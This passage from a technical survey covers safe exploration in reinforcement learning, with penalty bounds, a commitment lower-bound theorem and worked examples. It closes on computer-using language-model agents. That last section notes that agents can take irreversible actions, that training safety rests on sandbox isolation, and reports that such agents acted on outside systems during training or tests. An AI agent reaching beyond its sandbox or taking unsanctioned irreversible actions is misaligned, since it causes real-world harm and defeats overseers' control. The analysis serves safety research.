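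Features avoid this growth but can make it hard to choose an action. Amani and colleagues point out that even maximising a linear function over the actions their learner has certified can be intractable. Their simulations used action sets made of 100 line segments, for which the problem is easy.

In continuous spaces, Wendl and colleagues replace the search for the worst model with a penalty of λ times the model's standard deviation. Their proof requires

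λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ,

where n is the number of state variables, β the half-width of the confidence interval in standard deviations, σ the standard deviation of the disturbances, and C a bound on the cost and the kernel. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. If the penalties over a whole run are to add up to less than 1, the model's standard deviation has to be below about two millionths along the way. The planner can compute this bound easily, but it would reject almost every new action until the model was nearly perfect.

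### Enough information before the point of no return

A learner with a valid uncertainty set and a safe policy can still run out of safe experiments. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) turns the two-process argument into a theorem that covers this case. The learner must keep the probability of any violation during the run below η under every plausible model. Its regret is relative to a controller that knows the true model and obeys the same limit.

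A bold action can be worthwhile under a target model but unsafe under an alternative model. Saligrama defines commitment as the first action after which no safe continuation remains under the alternative. Data from that action cannot justify taking it, because they arrive only afterwards. The relevant quantity is therefore the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the learner's records under the two models, with the records stopped just before commitment.

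Let I be the largest divergence that a safe learner can achieve, and α the largest probability with which it may commit under the alternative. Under the target, the learner then fails to commit with probability at least

½e^(−I) − α.

Multiplying this by what commitment is worth gives a lower bound on regret, apart from a small correction for runs that violate the limit. If commitment always causes a violation under the alternative, α is at most η. The theorem holds without linear dynamics, Gaussian noise or the Markov property. For the machine with the button, I is zero, and a sharper version of the bound in the same paper gives exactly the 99% from the opening argument.

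For example, I is positive but bounded for a device with a limited heat reserve. At each step, the learner picks a command u between 0 and 1 and earns u. If the device is worn, the command uses up u² of a reserve of 2, and the learner observes u plus noise. If it is healthy, the command uses none of the reserve, and the learner observes only the noise. With noise of variance 1, I is at most 1 however long the learner waits to commit, because the squares of all commands before commitment add up to at most 2.

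Over 1,000 steps, a controller that knows the device is healthy earns a reward of 1,000, while one that stays safe for a worn device earns at most 45. If η is one in a million, the sharper bound implies that the learner fails to commit about 90% of the time, so on average it earns at least 860 less than the controller that knows the device is healthy.

The same thing can happen when the dynamics are linear and known. Consider

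x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 1 − p(t),

where the input p can cancel the constant push. There is also a second input, q. One of the two draws on a hidden reserve of 1, and the learner does not know which. It sees x exactly and gets a noisy reading of the amount drawn, again with variance 1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the cost is x² + p² + q². If p does not draw on the reserve, holding p at 1 costs about 1 per step, compared with about 4 for leaving x at 2. For long runs with η at most 1/T², the theorem gives a regret of at least 0.55 per step. Results such as those of Li and colleagues and of Hutchinson and colleagues avoid this because, under their assumptions, safe operation keeps producing information.

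Changing the equipment can remove the obstacle. If the heat reserve in the first example refills by 0.1 per step, the value of I can reach 51 over 1,000 steps, well above the 13.8 needed for an error probability of one in a million. A sensor that reads the remaining reserve also works, because one small test leaves a lasting difference that the learner can measure repeatedly.

Saligrama also proves that learning succeeds when a safe experiment is informative, can be repeated and returns the system to a common state. Suppose a car with unknown braking strength has to stop before a wall. In each episode, the learner picks an entry speed that would be safe under a pessimistic estimate of that strength, brakes fully and measures the deceleration. Every stop is safe and informative, and regret grows as √(T log T). A certainty-equivalent learner hits the wall in half of its episodes however much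 data it has, because its estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The overshoot shrinks, but the chance of at least one collision is 82% after 11 episodes.

This positive result covers a single unknown number with a known safe direction, and it relies on resets. A large gap remains between it and the lower bound, because a learner can get plenty of information from a system and still have no safe way to act on it. The lower bound does not apply to constraints that allow a limited amount of violation over a run, which is why the expected-cost methods can do better.

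### An agent that uses a computer

A language-model agent that uses a computer reads a screen or terminal and responds with clicks, keystrokes and commands. During reinforcement learning, it attempts many tasks, and the training algorithm uses the score of each attempt to adjust the network's weights. For such an agent, there is no known substitute for two of the requirements: an uncertainty set that contains the true dynamics, and structure with a proven error bound.

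The state of this process includes files, running programs, remote servers and the people who use them, and the agent sees only a small part of it. The same state rarely recurs, so counts like DOPE's would stay close to zero. A neural model could predict the results of commands, but like the neural networks of Wendl and colleagues, it would have no proven error bound.

Commands also can't be varied gradually, as the valve can. Deleting a test folder and deleting the only copy of a database may differ by a few characters, and a partial deletion would not be a safe way to discover the difference. A language model may well know from its training text that the second is dangerous, which is useful, but nobody has a bound on how often such knowledge is wrong. Without a valid set, there is no defined worst case to plan for, even if penalties like those of Wendl and colleagues remain easy to compute.

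A partial backup is available. If the agent works in an isolated virtual machine, its trainers can save a snapshot and restore it after each episode. This undoes any damage inside the machine, but it does not recall an email, reverse a payment or repair someone else's server. Stopping the agent is often safe too, but not when it is halfway through moving a database.

The agent can also repeat experiments in the isolated machine, so it can keep learning about what happens there, as with the braking car, but it may learn nothing about the outside world. If a simulated payment service and a real one look the same until the agent pays, the agent faces processes A and B again.

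The safety of training therefore depends on the isolation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that such agents had acted on outside systems during training or tests. Isolation would have to be one of the assumptions behind a guarantee, and it would need separate evidence, because the agent cannot safely test it by trying to escape.
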